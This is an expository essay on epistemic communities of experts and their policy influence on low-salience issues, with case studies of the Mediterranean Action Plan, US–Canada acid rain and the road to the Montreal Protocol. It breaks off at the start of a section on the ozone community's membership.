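# Expert networks that change policy without mass public concern

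## What an epistemic community is and how its influence can be tested

An epistemic community is a network of experts who agree on what causes a problem and what governments should do about it, and whom officials consult when they are unsure. The idea comes from international relations, where scholars took it up in the late 1980s and early 1990s to explain why governments with quite different interests sometimes adopted the same policy. Several of these policies concern matters that rarely decide elections, such as waste in the Mediterranean or the capital that banks must hold. Whether experts can influence governments on issues that most people ignore depends largely on what counts as an expert network and what counts as influence.

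### What the members share

Most later writers use the definition of an epistemic community that Peter Haas (1992) gave in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. He defined it as a network of professionals who have recognised expertise in a field and can speak with authority on the policy questions that arise there. Members may come from several disciplines and need not be natural scientists. They have four things in common.

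*Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making* (Olga Löblová, 2018) uses health technology assessment as a worked example for each. This is the practice of weighing the evidence on a treatment before a public payer agrees to cover it. It dates from the 1970s, when hospitals began buying computed tomography scanners. The scanners were exciting and very expensive, and experts had to predict their effects on patients and budgets.

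1. Members share normative beliefs, which give them a reason to act. In Löblová's example they think public money should pay only for treatments that work, or that work well enough for their price.
2. They share causal beliefs, about what produces the problem and therefore which action would reduce it. Here, they hold that decisions based on evidence lead to a better distribution of health care resources.
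3. They share notions of validity, meaning their own criteria for telling sound knowledge from unsound. Here, they accept that one can assess a treatment's value and put its benefits and costs into figures or categories.
4. They share a policy enterprise, a practical project to which they apply their skills in the belief that people will be better off for it. Here, they want governments to adopt health technology assessment.

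Haas used these elements to distinguish epistemic communities from similar groups. Members of a lobby or social movement want the same thing but need not agree on what causes the problem. Members of a scientific discipline agree on a body of knowledge without sharing a political aim. In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, while a group of Keynesians working for a specific set of policies could be an epistemic community. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Davis Cross (2013) distinguishes epistemic communities from advocacy networks, whose members come together over an ideal. She writes that campaigners for a free Tibet may take advice from human rights lawyers, but their motive is moral and does not derive from professional knowledge.

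Haas also proposed a test of behaviour. If new findings undermined their account of the causes, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas a lobby would continue. This is a good test in principle, but such clear findings are rare, and a researcher can't produce one on demand.

A group of experts is not necessarily an epistemic community. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities*, Cross (2015) examined two European Union bodies staffed by security experts, the European Defence Agency (about 130 professional staff) and the Intelligence Analysis Centre, and found an epistemic community in neither. She attributed this to strict hierarchy and a narrow mandate at the defence agency, and to a professional culture of secrecy at the intelligence centre, which discourages the informal talk through which shared views develop. Her signs of an epistemic community are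 that the group achieves more than its formal job requires, that its members know one another from earlier work, and that they have professional norms distinct from those of the surrounding bureaucracy.

### Where the idea came from

The idea goes back to 1935, when Ludwik Fleck wrote about the "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn described scientific communities whose members work within one paradigm, a shared set of beliefs and methods. The sociologist Burkart Holzner coined the phrase "epistemic community", in 1968 by Cross's account. He and his later co-author John Marx used it for people who share a faith in the scientific method. Haas found this definition too loose because people who trust the same method can still interpret ambiguous data in opposite ways.

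John Ruggie brought the term into the study of international politics in 1975, basing it on Michel Foucault's "episteme", a dominant way of looking at social reality. Demortain (2017) treats Ruggie's article as the first application to the field, but Cross credits Ernst Haas, who taught Ruggie and was Peter Haas's father. Ernst Haas wanted experts' beliefs to pass tests that people outside the group would also recognise. Peter Haas required only that they pass the experts' own tests, because he doubted that outsiders could identify or judge them. His theory is therefore about influence, which an epistemic community can have even if its advice is wrong.

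### From uncertainty to lasting rules

Haas's causal sequence begins with officials who do not know what their state's interests are or how to pursue them, although most theories of international relations assume that states know both. A minister who hears that gas from spray cans may be destroying the ozone layer cannot work out the national interest from a party programme. Haas, citing Jon Elster, says that officials in that position can at most list the possible outcomes, without giving them probabilities. They need someone to describe the physical or social process and what would follow from acting on it. They don't always realise this, and Haas thinks it often takes a crisis or a shock to make them ask.

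Experts then interpret the problem for officials by explaining its causes, the likely results of each course of action and the links to other issues. They may also show who would gain and who would lose. This can change what officials believe is in their country's interest, which is the theory's central claim. Experts also rule out options that, by their account of the causes, cannot work, but officials still make the choice.

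The last stage is institutionalisation. Experts take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and their views become part of the procedures that later staff follow. These views can last a long time because organisations seldom reopen old decisions unless something goes wrong. Emanuel Adler and Peter Haas (1992) argue in *Epistemic Communities, World Order, and the Creation of a Reflective Research Program* that the influence of such groups persists mainly through the institutions they help to create. The policy spreads abroad because experts in several countries give similar advice and because officials they have persuaded then press other governments.

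In Poland, Löblová writes, specialists in health technology assessment ran workshops for officials from the health ministry and the public payer. Some of the leading specialists then gained influence inside the ministry, where they convinced the minister that their method would solve two urgent problems: how to comply with a European directive and how to define a basic package of health services.

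Haas concedes that some officials consult experts because they want backing for a policy they have already chosen, an excuse to wait, or someone to share the blame if things go badly. Claire Dunlop's *Epistemic Communities* (2011) gives this more weight. It separates expert groups that form on their own from groups that governments assemble, and points to the Delors Committee, which supplied the technical means for a European monetary union that political leaders already wanted. An analyst who traced the aim of monetary union to that committee would have the causation backwards. Haas argues in response that experts whom politicians call in for political reasons sometimes take the policy further than the politicians had planned. That can happen, but analysts have to show it in each case.

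### Public salience

Public salience is how much weight the general public gives an issue, as distinct from its opinion on that issue. For example, nearly everyone may want sound banks while hardly anyone thinks about bank rules when voting.

The most common measure of public concern is a survey question that asks people to name the most important problem facing their country. Good Authority, a political science website, notes that a recession or a pandemic can push immigration out of people's answers even when nothing about immigration has changed, and that researchers dispute how well the answers predict votes. The question also makes concern about obscure issues hard to measure. It ranks problems against each other, so an issue that worries many people a little can score close to zero, the same as one that nobody has heard of.

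Researchers therefore also look for other signs of public concern, such as the volume of news coverage, votes, and letters to legislators. *Issue Salience and Public Opinion*, which analyses a 1988 telephone survey of 746 Indiana residents about the federal budget deficit, gives some reason to trust the signs that come from citizens themselves. People who gave the deficit more weight knew more about it, held stronger opinions, and were more likely to vote, sign petitions, attend meetings and write letters. The weight they gave it was also associated with which solutions they favoured, so salience and opinion are harder to separate in data than in theory. News coverage is a weaker guide because it reflects editors' choices. Dennison (2019), in *A review of public issue salience*, writes that the concept itself remains underspecified and at times contradictory. A claim that the public did not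 care is safest when several of these measures agree.

Elite attention should be measured separately from public attention, because a ministry can spend its whole week on an issue the public knows nothing about. Dennison and Kriesi (2023), in *Explaining Europe's transformed electoral landscape*, distinguish public salience from party agendas and argue that the public's priorities shape those agendas more than the agendas shape the public's priorities. Lowry and Joslyn (2014), in *The Determinants of Salience of Energy Issues*, likewise note that salience affects how political elites behave. If this is right, politicians have little electoral reason to attend to an issue the public ignores, so someone else has to bring it to them. That could be experts, but it could equally be an industry or a foreign government.

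Scholars disagree about whether low salience helps experts. Haas reports that earlier scholars found that contacts between officials in different countries waned as issues gained salience and became high politics. He reads John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War as showing that experts could reach agreement only in areas away from intense political activity. Claudio Radaelli, by contrast, expects experts to be more persuasive when an issue is both uncertain and politically salient. Haas also allows that experts' findings can reach the news and put officials under public pressure. Pepper Culpepper expects organised business to prevail in policymaking on low-salience issues, which he calls "quiet politics". A lack of public concern therefore does not by itself favour experts, and in some cases public alarm may have caused policy changes that are credited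 to their advice.

### When experts persuade

Cross condenses a summary by Anthony Zito into a table of the conditions for influence that earlier studies propose. The table includes Radaelli's claim about political salience, and the other main conditions are listed below.

| Condition | Experts are more likely to persuade when |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | the issue is new or complex, or officials are unhappy with past policy |
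| Access | they can reach all the top decision-makers they need, and can anticipate what other players want |
| Stage of policy | they shape the terms of the first debate, or work in a technical phase |
| Rivals | competing networks are less cohesive or less sure of their aims |
| Evidence | respected quantitative data exist, and the issue concerns natural rather than social systems |
| Fit | their aims are compatible with the norms of existing institutions |

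These conditions come from separate studies, many of them about the European Union, and they overlap. Experts with good access tend to arrive early, and solid numbers help them prevail over rivals. The condition about fit is a problem for the theory, because if experts persuade mostly when their aims suit existing institutions, governments might have adopted some of the same policies without them.

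Cross doubts that uncertainty, which Haas puts at the start of his sequence, explains experts' influence. She argues that uncertainty is nearly constant in international affairs and that its degree need not match how much experts achieve. A crisis may get experts invited to advise, but they may still fail to change policy. Her point has force because something present almost everywhere cannot explain why experts succeed in one place and fail in another.

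Her own hypothesis is that more cohesive communities have more influence. She would gauge cohesion by how a group selects and trains its members, how often and how well they meet, how far they share professional norms, and whether they have a common culture. One of her examples is the European Union's military committee. When capitals send their senior officers firm instructions that contradict a consensus in the committee, the officers often stay away and let their deputies read the instructions out. She also cites cholera. For much of the nineteenth century, scientists could not agree whether a microbe or foul vapours caused it. Once they agreed, in the late 1890s, governments were able to adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time.

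The cholera story fits the hypothesis, although agreement on a fact is not quite the same as the social bonds Cross means. The test can also become circular, because a researcher who knows that the experts won can easily describe them as united. The evidence of cohesion should therefore come from before the decision.

### How to test for influence

Haas admits that the research is painstaking. The investigator first identifies the community's members, for example from names that recur on delegation lists or among the drafters of background papers, and then uses early publications, testimony to legislatures and interviews to learn what they believed. The investigator then follows what the members did and whom they reached, identifies plausible outcomes that their influence prevented, and tests rival explanations.

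The method's strength comes from comparison. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where the community was active with others where it was not, and comparing policy before, during and after the active period. If governments with active experts adopt strict rules while similar governments without them do nothing, the case for expert influence gets stronger. If both groups adopt the rules, another cause, such as pressure from a powerful state, becomes more likely. Even a clear difference between the groups doesn't prove influence, because governments that already intend to act may be more likely to hire experts. Examining policy before the experts arrived reduces this uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

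A larger weakness is that scholars tend to study experts who won. A study of ten successful networks that all had access to ministers can't show that access made the difference, because ten failed networks may have had the same access. Haas found cases in which experts brought about international coordination, but Dunlop regards these as extreme examples that show the most experts can achieve. She also counted 638 works that cite his 1992 article and concluded that few of them identify a community by its four shared elements. Most use the term loosely for any group of experts who give advice, so there are far fewer real tests than the number of citations suggests.

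Dunlop would judge experts more by what officials learn from them than by the policy that results, since experts are seldom present when governments decide. This is fairer to the experts, but it is a much weaker test, because officials can learn a great deal without changing any policy.

Studying failures is the better remedy. In her doctoral research, which draws on 77 interviews, Löblová compared Poland with the Czech Republic. Poland created an agency for health technology assessment in 2005. The Czech Republic debated one between 2011 and 2013 but did not create it, although she found that local experts had clear influence in both countries. An active and influential community is therefore not enough to ensure that a policy is adopted. Her later article offers several possible reasons why a similar effort stalled at the European level, including rival groups, governments that guard control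 of their own health systems, and officials who had little demand for the experts' advice because they saw no pressing problem it could solve.

Haas's procedure includes no measure of public concern, so anyone claiming that experts prevailed without public concern has to add one. The polls, news coverage or letters used must date from when officials were deciding, because a treaty can put a little-noticed issue in the news.

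## The Mediterranean: marine scientists inside environment ministries

The Mediterranean Action Plan, or Med Plan, is a 1975 agreement under which the states around the Mediterranean study and control its pollution. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsored it. Peter Haas's article *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), which drew on more than ninety interviews, made the plan the best-known example of an epistemic community at work. He wanted to know why governments that had little reason to trust one another, some of which saw pollution as a rich country's worry, adopted similar controls.

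### The pollution and the treaty

Officials in several coastal states began calling for action in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They concentrated on oil because it was visible. Tar washed up on beaches, and the sea was one of the world's busiest tanker routes. Scientific meetings then revealed many other pollutants, most of which came from land in sewage, factory waste and river water. Haas puts the share from land at about 85 percent, but the early figures were uncertain. Frantzi and Lovett (2008), in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, write that the first regional survey put the share at up to 80 percent, based on quick estimates rather than measurements. Its sponsors later withdrew it because of errors, but by then it had alarmed UNEP and the governments.

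If most of the pollution came from land, controlling it would be expensive. A government can regulate foreign tankers at little cost to its own citizens, but sewage and industrial waste need treatment plants, which a country's own towns and factories have to pay for while its neighbours share the benefit. The tourism industry was a further obstacle because it vigorously opposed any public admission of environmental risk, as Haas writes in a later chapter, *Environment*.

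The cost also divided north from south. The southern countries had not yet industrialised as France and Italy had, and their governments suspected that pollution controls would hold back their new industries. Algeria's president, Houari Boumédiène, said in the early 1970s that he was against improving the environment if it meant less bread for Algerians.

The Food and Agriculture Organization, another United Nations body, prepared a first draft treaty in 1974. Later that year the governments turned to UNEP, which was two years old. They adopted the Med Plan in 1975 and signed its legal part, the Barcelona Convention, in 1976. The Convention lists the kinds of pollution that states should deal with and leaves the rules to separate protocols. Governments had signed four of these by 1982.

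| Protocol | Signed | In force | What states agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumping | 1976 | 1978 | ban the dumping of some substances from ships and aircraft, and require permits for others |
| Emergencies | 1976 | 1978 | tell each other about oil spills and cooperate in cleaning them up |
| Land-based sources | 1980 | 1983 | ban or strictly limit listed pollutants that reach the sea from outfalls, rivers and the air |
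| Protected areas | 1982 | 1986 | encourage marine parks and the protection of historical sites |

The third protocol is the hardest to explain because it covers the kind of pollution that is most expensive to control, and the southern governments had the most reason to refuse it.

### How UNEP built its alliance

UNEP could not order governments to act, so its staff, led on this subject by the Yugoslav marine scientist Stjepan Keckes, looked for allies who could press them from within.

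They began by defining the problem broadly. With the help of forty marine experts from the region, they drew up a plan that covered much more than oil. Under the Convention, pollution is any substance or energy that people put into the sea, directly or indirectly, and that is likely to harm marine life, human health, fishing or other uses of the water. This definition made scientific sense, since pollutants reach the sea by many routes, and it also helped to recruit people. A chemist who measured mercury and a microbiologist who tested bathing water could both join the programme, and a government that cared about only one pollutant would probably find it covered.

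The research programme, called MED POL, started in 1975 with seven pilot projects. At first UNEP and other United Nations agencies paid for it. Governments named the national laboratories that would take part, and UNEP directed most of the money to the countries that needed it most, whose scientists received instruments and training. Laboratories had been measuring pollution in different ways, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's marine laboratory in Monaco organised exercises to make their results comparable.

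UNEP also invited scientists to its meetings as individuals rather than government delegates, so they did not have to defend an official position. They got to know colleagues from countries that were on bad terms with their own.

These scientists came to share methods, a belief that pollution from land, rivers, air and ships was a single problem, and a wish for governments to control it as a whole. They therefore fit the definition of an epistemic community fairly well. But UNEP helped create this community by paying to develop marine science in many southern countries, which had hardly any before the plan. The experts who later pressed their governments to support the plan owed part of their careers to it, so they may have been more loyal to it than they would have been on the evidence alone.

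### What happened in different countries

Haas found that states where the scientists became established in the administration generally adopted stronger controls and supported the plan more firmly than other states did.

Algeria is his strongest case because its government started out hostile and did not sign the Convention in 1976. Training and instruments from UNEP allowed Algerian scientists to measure the pollution along their own coast and take the results to officials, and people who shared their views gained influence in environmental bodies. Algeria joined the Convention in 1981. In 1983 it passed a general environmental law and joined the protocol on land-based sources. The change of president is another possible explanation, since Boumédiène died in 1978 and his successor, Chadli Bendjedid, gave heavy industry a lower priority. But that doesn't explain why the government chose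 these particular controls.

Similarly, Egypt's government created an environmental affairs agency in 1982, marine scientists gained a channel into policy, and Egypt came to support the plan. In Greece and Israel, specialists also worked in or advised the offices responsible for the environment, and they could use their governments' international commitments to argue for stronger measures at home.

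Italy had plenty of marine scientists and a heavily industrialised coast, but no environment ministry until 1986. Several other ministries shared responsibility, so the scientists had no single office from which to direct policy, and Italy was slow to act. Comparing Italy with Algeria helps separate the effects of expertise and access, because Italy had more marine expertise but its scientists had less access to policymaking.

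France had created an environment ministry in 1971 and was a major funder of the research. But the foreign ministry controlled what France said abroad and could overrule the environment ministry when it thought other interests were at stake. France blocked money for studies that might have undercut its position in the talks on land-based pollution, including work on how pollutants travel through the air (Haas's 1990 book on the plan, cited in Kütting (2000), *Distinguishing between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*). Participants had agreed on thirteen research projects by 1976 and completed only two of them.

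Some states had very few marine scientists for UNEP to recruit. Their governments could attend the meetings and accept the equipment, but hardly anyone inside the administration pressed for controls, and these states took a smaller part in the plan.

The dates on which states joined the land-based protocol only partly fit this comparison. Algeria and Egypt joined in 1983, two years before Italy, as Haas's account would suggest. But France had already joined in 1982, while Greece waited until 1987 and Israel until 1991, although both had specialists in government. Ratification is a poor measure of what a government does, because a state can ratify without regulating, or the reverse. Still, the dates suggest that having experts in the right office did not reliably lead states to commit quickly.

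### Persuasion or control of ministries

Haas found that most of the change happened because scientists and their allies took over the offices that made environmental policy. In his words, the plan "altered the balance of power within the Mediterranean governments". The scientists also persuaded some officials with evidence, but this accounted for only a little of the change. Most senior politicians did not come to think about the sea as an ecologist would.

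This differs somewhat from the theory as he set it out in 1992, in which experts change what officials believe to be in their country's interest. In the Mediterranean, new officials who already held the experts' beliefs often took control of the subject without persuading the old ones.

The timing made this easier. Most governments had to designate environmental bodies to prepare reports for the 1972 United Nations environment conference in Stockholm. The new offices needed people who understood pollution, and there were few. Haas writes that officials were "genuinely unaware" of what their countries were putting into the sea. They also did not know which groups at home would support or oppose controls. He thinks this let politicians take gambles they would probably have avoided if they had foreseen how strongly industry would object.

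That last point suggests that companies had little reason to fight the experts' policies at first, because they didn't yet know what the policies would cost them. Experts lose this advantage when someone tries to enforce a policy and companies learn its cost.

Another possibility is that the governments that hired scientists already meant to reduce pollution. Algeria's earlier opposition is good evidence against this, but the possibility is much harder to rule out in Greece or Israel.

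Haas considered two other explanations, which Frantzi summarises in a handbook chapter, *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness*. One is that France, as the strongest state in the region, imposed the plan. If so, the plan should have covered mainly the pollutants France cared about, and it should have weakened as French influence declined. Instead it continued, and both France and the weaker states increased their support. The other explanation is that the richer northern states imposed their preferences on the south. Haas rejected this because the final terms were a compromise between the two sides. These are reasonable arguments that power doesn't explain everything, but the blocked research projects show that it still mattered.

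The political scientist Jon Birger Skjærseth has a simpler explanation for why poorer countries took part. According to Frantzi, he points out that they received training and monitoring equipment while UNEP carried the financial burden, at least until 1979. The plan also gave hostile neighbours a respectable reason to meet. Both motives could lead a government to sign a convention with vague goals, but they explain less well why it would then impose costs on its own factories. The European Community's own environmental requirements could explain some of what France, Italy and Greece did, but Algeria, Egypt and Israel were not members.

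### How much the public cared

Haas did not find that public pressure drove the plan. Environmental movements were weak in much of the region, and in several states voters could not have punished a minister who ignored marine pollution. Algeria, Egypt, Libya and Syria had authoritarian governments, and Spain did not hold a free election until 1977. In his later chapter, Haas mentions the rise of green parties and the spread of civil society but dates most such changes to the early 1990s, after twenty years of progress on environmental treaties. Public concern would also be a poor explanation for the contrast between Algeria and Italy, unless Algerians cared more about pollution than Italians did.

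The public had some awareness of the pollution, which people could see and smell. Jacques Cousteau, the French underwater explorer famous for his films, warned that the Mediterranean was dying, and he could reach far more people than any government scientist. In Algeria, fish kills near the coast caused local alarm, which helped scientists reach officials who might not otherwise have listened. Frantzi and Lovett even summarise Haas's history as experts raising public concern and then initiating the negotiations.

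Public concern was probably low but not absent. Cousteau's warnings may have helped draw ministers' attention to the sea, but they can't explain why governments extended the rules from visible oil to metals and pesticides, which people could not see. That extension followed the scientists' account of the problem. A firmer judgement would need surveys or counts of news coverage from before 1976, and even those would be hard to interpret in countries with a controlled press.

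### Whether the sea became cleaner

Haas considered the plan a success, mainly because governments had changed their policies to comply with it. He also pointed to the state of bathing beaches and to emissions of pollutants. In his later chapter he went further and wrote that the plan had "reversed much of the decline" of the sea.

The data give this stronger claim little support. Countries in the plan have monitored few things fairly well, and bathing water is one of them. But a cleaner beach mostly shows that a town has dealt with its sewage, and a town that depends on tourists has good reasons to do that without a treaty. Data on emissions are much sparser. Frantzi and Lovett found that only four countries had supplied MED POL with data on discharges from their towns and factories for 2001 to 2003. Only three supplied data on rivers for 2000 to 2004. Where measurements were missing, officials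 used standard factors to estimate emissions from each kind of source.

Kütting has a more basic objection. She distinguishes institutional effectiveness (how well an agreement works as an organisation and whether it changes its members' behaviour) from environmental effectiveness (whether it prevents or repairs environmental damage). States can comply fully with a treaty that requires very little.

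She goes through the protocols to show that they asked for little. The first two covered dumping and accidents but not the oil that tankers routinely release when they load and unload, although oil was the planners' main worry at the time. The protocol on land-based pollution listed pollutants for states to control but set no emission limits, requiring only that states adopt guidelines progressively. In 1985 the members declared ten priority targets for the following decade but never made them part of the legal agreement. Even the list of pollutants in the land-based protocol came from negotiators rather than the scientists, and was based on European Community law and similar rules for the north-east Atlantic.

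This last detail weakens Haas's account more than Kütting's general complaint does. If the experts had the influence he describes, one would expect their own research to have shaped the rules. He could reply that they got land-based pollution into the treaty at all, and that borrowing a ready-made list sensibly saved time. That is a fair answer, but it reduces his claim to saying that the experts helped decide what the agreement covered and had much less effect on how strict it was.

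Kütting's standard is demanding, and she accepts that members cooperated for decades in a politically unstable region. Her evidence also predates 1997, when MED POL helped the countries agree on a programme with target dates. It called on them to halve their discharges of mercury, cadmium and lead by 2005 and to phase them out as far as possible by 2025.

### Whether scientists still drive the plan

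Frantzi and Lovett asked whether scientific experts, who had helped create the plan, were also the driving force in its later operation. Haas could not answer this question because he wrote his study while the plan was still fairly new. They analysed MED POL's pollution data, read the plan's policy documents and scientific publications, and conducted 25 interviews with administrators and scientists.

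The data, the only raw measurements open to the public, covered 1975 to 1993. They included about 10,000 samples of marine life tested for metals and other trace elements, and about 4,000 tested for chlorinated compounds such as the pesticide DDT. Nobody could tell from them whether the Mediterranean had become cleaner or dirtier. The samples came from hundreds of places and many species, whose tissues absorb pollutants differently. Of 812 stations that tested for trace elements, 727 had fewer than 25 observations. The best series for mercury came from one species of fish at a station in Haifa, with 98 observations over six years, and it showed no obvious trend. For polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of industrial chemicals, the best station had 16 observations in three years.

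Later monitoring was not much better. Only eleven countries signed monitoring agreements between 1999 and 2004. Most of the others ran their own programmes but didn't report the results to MED POL. Training did continue, with 22 courses for 481 participants between 1998 and 2004. Frantzi and Lovett concluded that Haas's theory explains how the plan was formed but not how it operated by the time of their study.

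Their conclusion about the later period seems right, but the poor data support it less than they may appear to. The experts were influential in the 1970s even though their data were worse then and the survey that alarmed governments contained errors. Stronger evidence is that governments no longer seemed to need much from the experts. Kütting had similarly observed that research in the 1980s and early 1990s produced publications and technical reports that governments did not act on.

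Thirty years on, people who worked with the plan still disagreed about what it had achieved. *Exploring discourses on international environmental regime effectiveness* grouped 25 officials, scientists, consultants and campaigners by how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 44 statements, and found four distinct viewpoints. Two groups thought the Convention had definitely been a success compared with what would have happened in the region without it. A third group strongly disagreed, and the fourth mildly disagreed. The groups split in the same way over whether the plan had influenced policy in countries where the environment was a low priority, which is very close to Haas's central claim. All four agreed that the plan lacked clear targets with dates. With so few participants, the study can't show how common each view was.

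### The plan at fifty

Twenty-one coastal states and the European Union now belong to the Convention, and all seven of its protocols are in force. The members met in Cairo in December 2025, fifty years after the plan began. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–5 December 2025* (2025), the sea is warming 20 percent faster than the global average and receives more than 200,000 tons of plastic waste a year. PERSEUS, an earlier European Union research project, had also found that pressures on the Mediterranean were still increasing.

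These facts cast doubt on the claim that the plan reversed much of the sea's decline, but they don't prove that it failed. No regional treaty could stop the sea from warming, and without the plan, growth in population and industry on the coast might have made the water even dirtier. At the meeting, the head of the regional fisheries commission reported that fishing and fish farming were on average close to sustainable, but his commission is a separate body, so little of this can be credited to the Med Plan.

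Governments still neglect their less visible duties. The chair of the plan's compliance committee told the meeting that few of them submit the national reports they owe. The members agreed that those who had fallen behind could cover several two-year periods in one report, and asked for the reports on 2024 and 2025 by December 2026. They also adopted two more parts of the form states use to report how they are carrying out the land-based protocol, 45 years after signing that protocol. The 1997 programme's deadline for phasing out heavy metals came the same year, and the members endorsed a new set of national action plans for 2026 to 2035. Planned funding fell from about 45.5 million euros for 2024 and 2025 to 37.6 million for the next two years.

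Experts still have a secure place in the procedure. When organisations proposed changes to the text on monitoring the sea's ecosystems, the secretariat answered that the Convention's scientific bodies had worked on it at length and would have to review any alterations. This is what Haas means by institutionalisation, since the scientists' right to be consulted has outlasted the people who first won it. That right did not extend to everything. In the plan for adapting to climate change, delegates settled on a compromise that left out proposed references to the entire life cycle of plastic, which would have drawn attention to how much plastic countries produce as well as how they dispose of it. Experts seem to have kept control over how the plan describes and measures the sea, while governments decide how much to do about it.

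### The missing agreement on acid rain

Haas ended his 1989 article by using his argument to explain why the United States and Canada had no treaty on sulphur dioxide pollution. Power stations and smelters in both countries release the gas, which can travel hundreds of miles and fall as acid rain. Canada had been asking for a joint agreement for years, and many scientists on both sides of the border supported cuts in emissions. Haas attributed the lack of an agreement to the experts' weak position in the United States government. They had not gained the influence over policy that their counterparts had in some Mediterranean countries, and President Ronald Reagan's administration held that the problem needed more research.

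In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required the United States to cut annual sulphur dioxide emissions by ten million tons from their 1980 level. Power companies could buy and sell permits to emit, so that the cuts would happen where they were cheapest. In March 1991 the United States and Canada signed an Air Quality Agreement that included commitments on acid rain.

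Part of this fits Haas's explanation, because policy moved quickly once people more open to the experts' case took office. The basic science had not changed much since 1983, when a committee of the United States National Academy of Sciences reported that lower emissions would reduce acid rain roughly in proportion. But Bush had appointed William Reilly, a former head of the World Wildlife Fund in the United States, to run the Environmental Protection Agency. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine, who supported acid rain controls, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader.

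But experts did not put those people there. Bush had promised during the 1988 election campaign to be an environmental president, when Americans were paying more attention to pollution, and the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989 added to their concern. The order of events also differed from that in the Mediterranean, where an international plan helped scientists gain power at home and domestic laws followed. The United States passed its own law first, then made commitments to Canada that rested largely on it. The acid rain case therefore supports Haas's view that expert agreement achieves little without access to government, but not the idea that experts can win that access without public attention, because voters and elections did much to secure it.

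## How scientists reached the ozone negotiators, 1974 to 1987

While Reagan's administration was telling Canada that acid rain needed more research, it was pressing other governments for a treaty on ozone depletion, whose science was just as incomplete. That treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that companies used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. Most atmospheric scientists expected CFCs to damage the ozone layer. Unlike the acid rain experts, the ozone experts had allies in the offices that wrote the American negotiating position.

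### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are useful because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, they do not break down in the lower atmosphere, and they drift upward for years until they reach the stratosphere, which begins 8 to 16 kilometres above the ground. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split the molecules and free their chlorine atoms.

A free chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone (O₃) and leaves ordinary oxygen (O₂). It then gives up the atom it took when it meets another loose oxygen atom:

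Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and can harm crops.

Because the gases drift upward slowly, the damage lags behind the emissions. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), a group of American agencies, reported that ozone would keep falling for about a decade after all releases stopped, and might take a century or more to recover. If a government waited to act until it could measure the loss, the loss would therefore keep growing even after it acted.

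### From a hypothesis to a shared assessment

The British inventor James Lovelock first found CFCs in the air with an instrument he had built, but he assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. Few people outside the field noticed until the two presented the idea at a large chemistry conference that September.

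The federal task force began work four months later. Its members estimated that CFCs had already reduced ozone by 0.5 to 1 percent, and that the loss would eventually reach about 7 percent if releases continued at the 1972 rate. They could not measure the existing loss, because ozone naturally varies by more than that from day to day and year to year. Only an average fall of 5 to 10 percent, lasting several years, would have been detectable. They still recommended restricting CFCs by January 1978 if the National Academy of Sciences agreed with them. Congress added ozone protection to the Clean Air Act in 1977, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, after a public campaign had turned many consumers against them.

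The forecasts then became less alarming. In 1982 the Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 9 percent, and in 1984 only 2 to 4 percent, according to a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The explanation of how chlorine destroys ozone still held, but the lower figures gave governments a reason to wait.

The negotiators also had several competing reports to choose from. Robert Watson, a British atmospheric scientist at NASA, recalled in an interview for a University of Nottingham blog (Gibson 2015) that industry and others focused more on the differences between national studies than on what they had in common. He tried to replace the German, British and American reports with a single international one, with some success in 1980 and much more in 1985.

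The 1985 assessment filled three volumes. NOAA's *Model Predictions* describes how the assessment's organisers gave several groups of modellers the same emission scenarios, chemical reaction rates and data on sunlight for their forecasts. Each group kept its own treatment of how air moves. Because the groups used the same chemistry, readers could tell that it was not the reason for any differences between the forecasts. UNEP's ozone committee gave delegates a summary of the science (1986) when treaty talks opened in December 1986.

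In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that about 40 percent of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each southern spring. NASA confirmed it from satellite data that August. The "ozone hole" showed that large losses could happen quickly. None of the models had predicted it, which meant the modellers had missed something important.

### What scientists had not proved by 1987

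When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. *330 – Stratospheric Ozone* (2024), a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, includes draft Senate testimony from that May by Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA. He wrote that the agency's decisions assumed too little was known to blame CFCs for the hole or to say whether it mattered for the rest of the globe, although early results from an Antarctic expedition pointed to chlorine. NASA aircraft were flying through the hole while the delegates met in Montreal. In October, the Harvard chemist Michael McElroy told Congress there was no longer reason to doubt that industrial gases were largely responsible.

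In 1987, scientists still had not agreed that ozone was falling worldwide. *Chemistry and the Environment* identifies the Ozone Trends Panel's 1988 report as the first broad scientific consensus that ozone had fallen over much of the globe by more than natural variation could explain. The effects of ozone loss on people and nature were also uncertain. The outside scientists who reviewed the EPA's five-volume risk assessment praised it but thought skin cancer was the only risk that could be quantified.

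The case for the treaty rested on a well-understood chemical mechanism, on forecasts, and on the long delay before any remedy could take effect. Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*, describe the treaty as an early use of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious threat before they are certain of cause and effect. Haas expects officials to turn to experts under this kind of uncertainty.

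### Who belonged to the community

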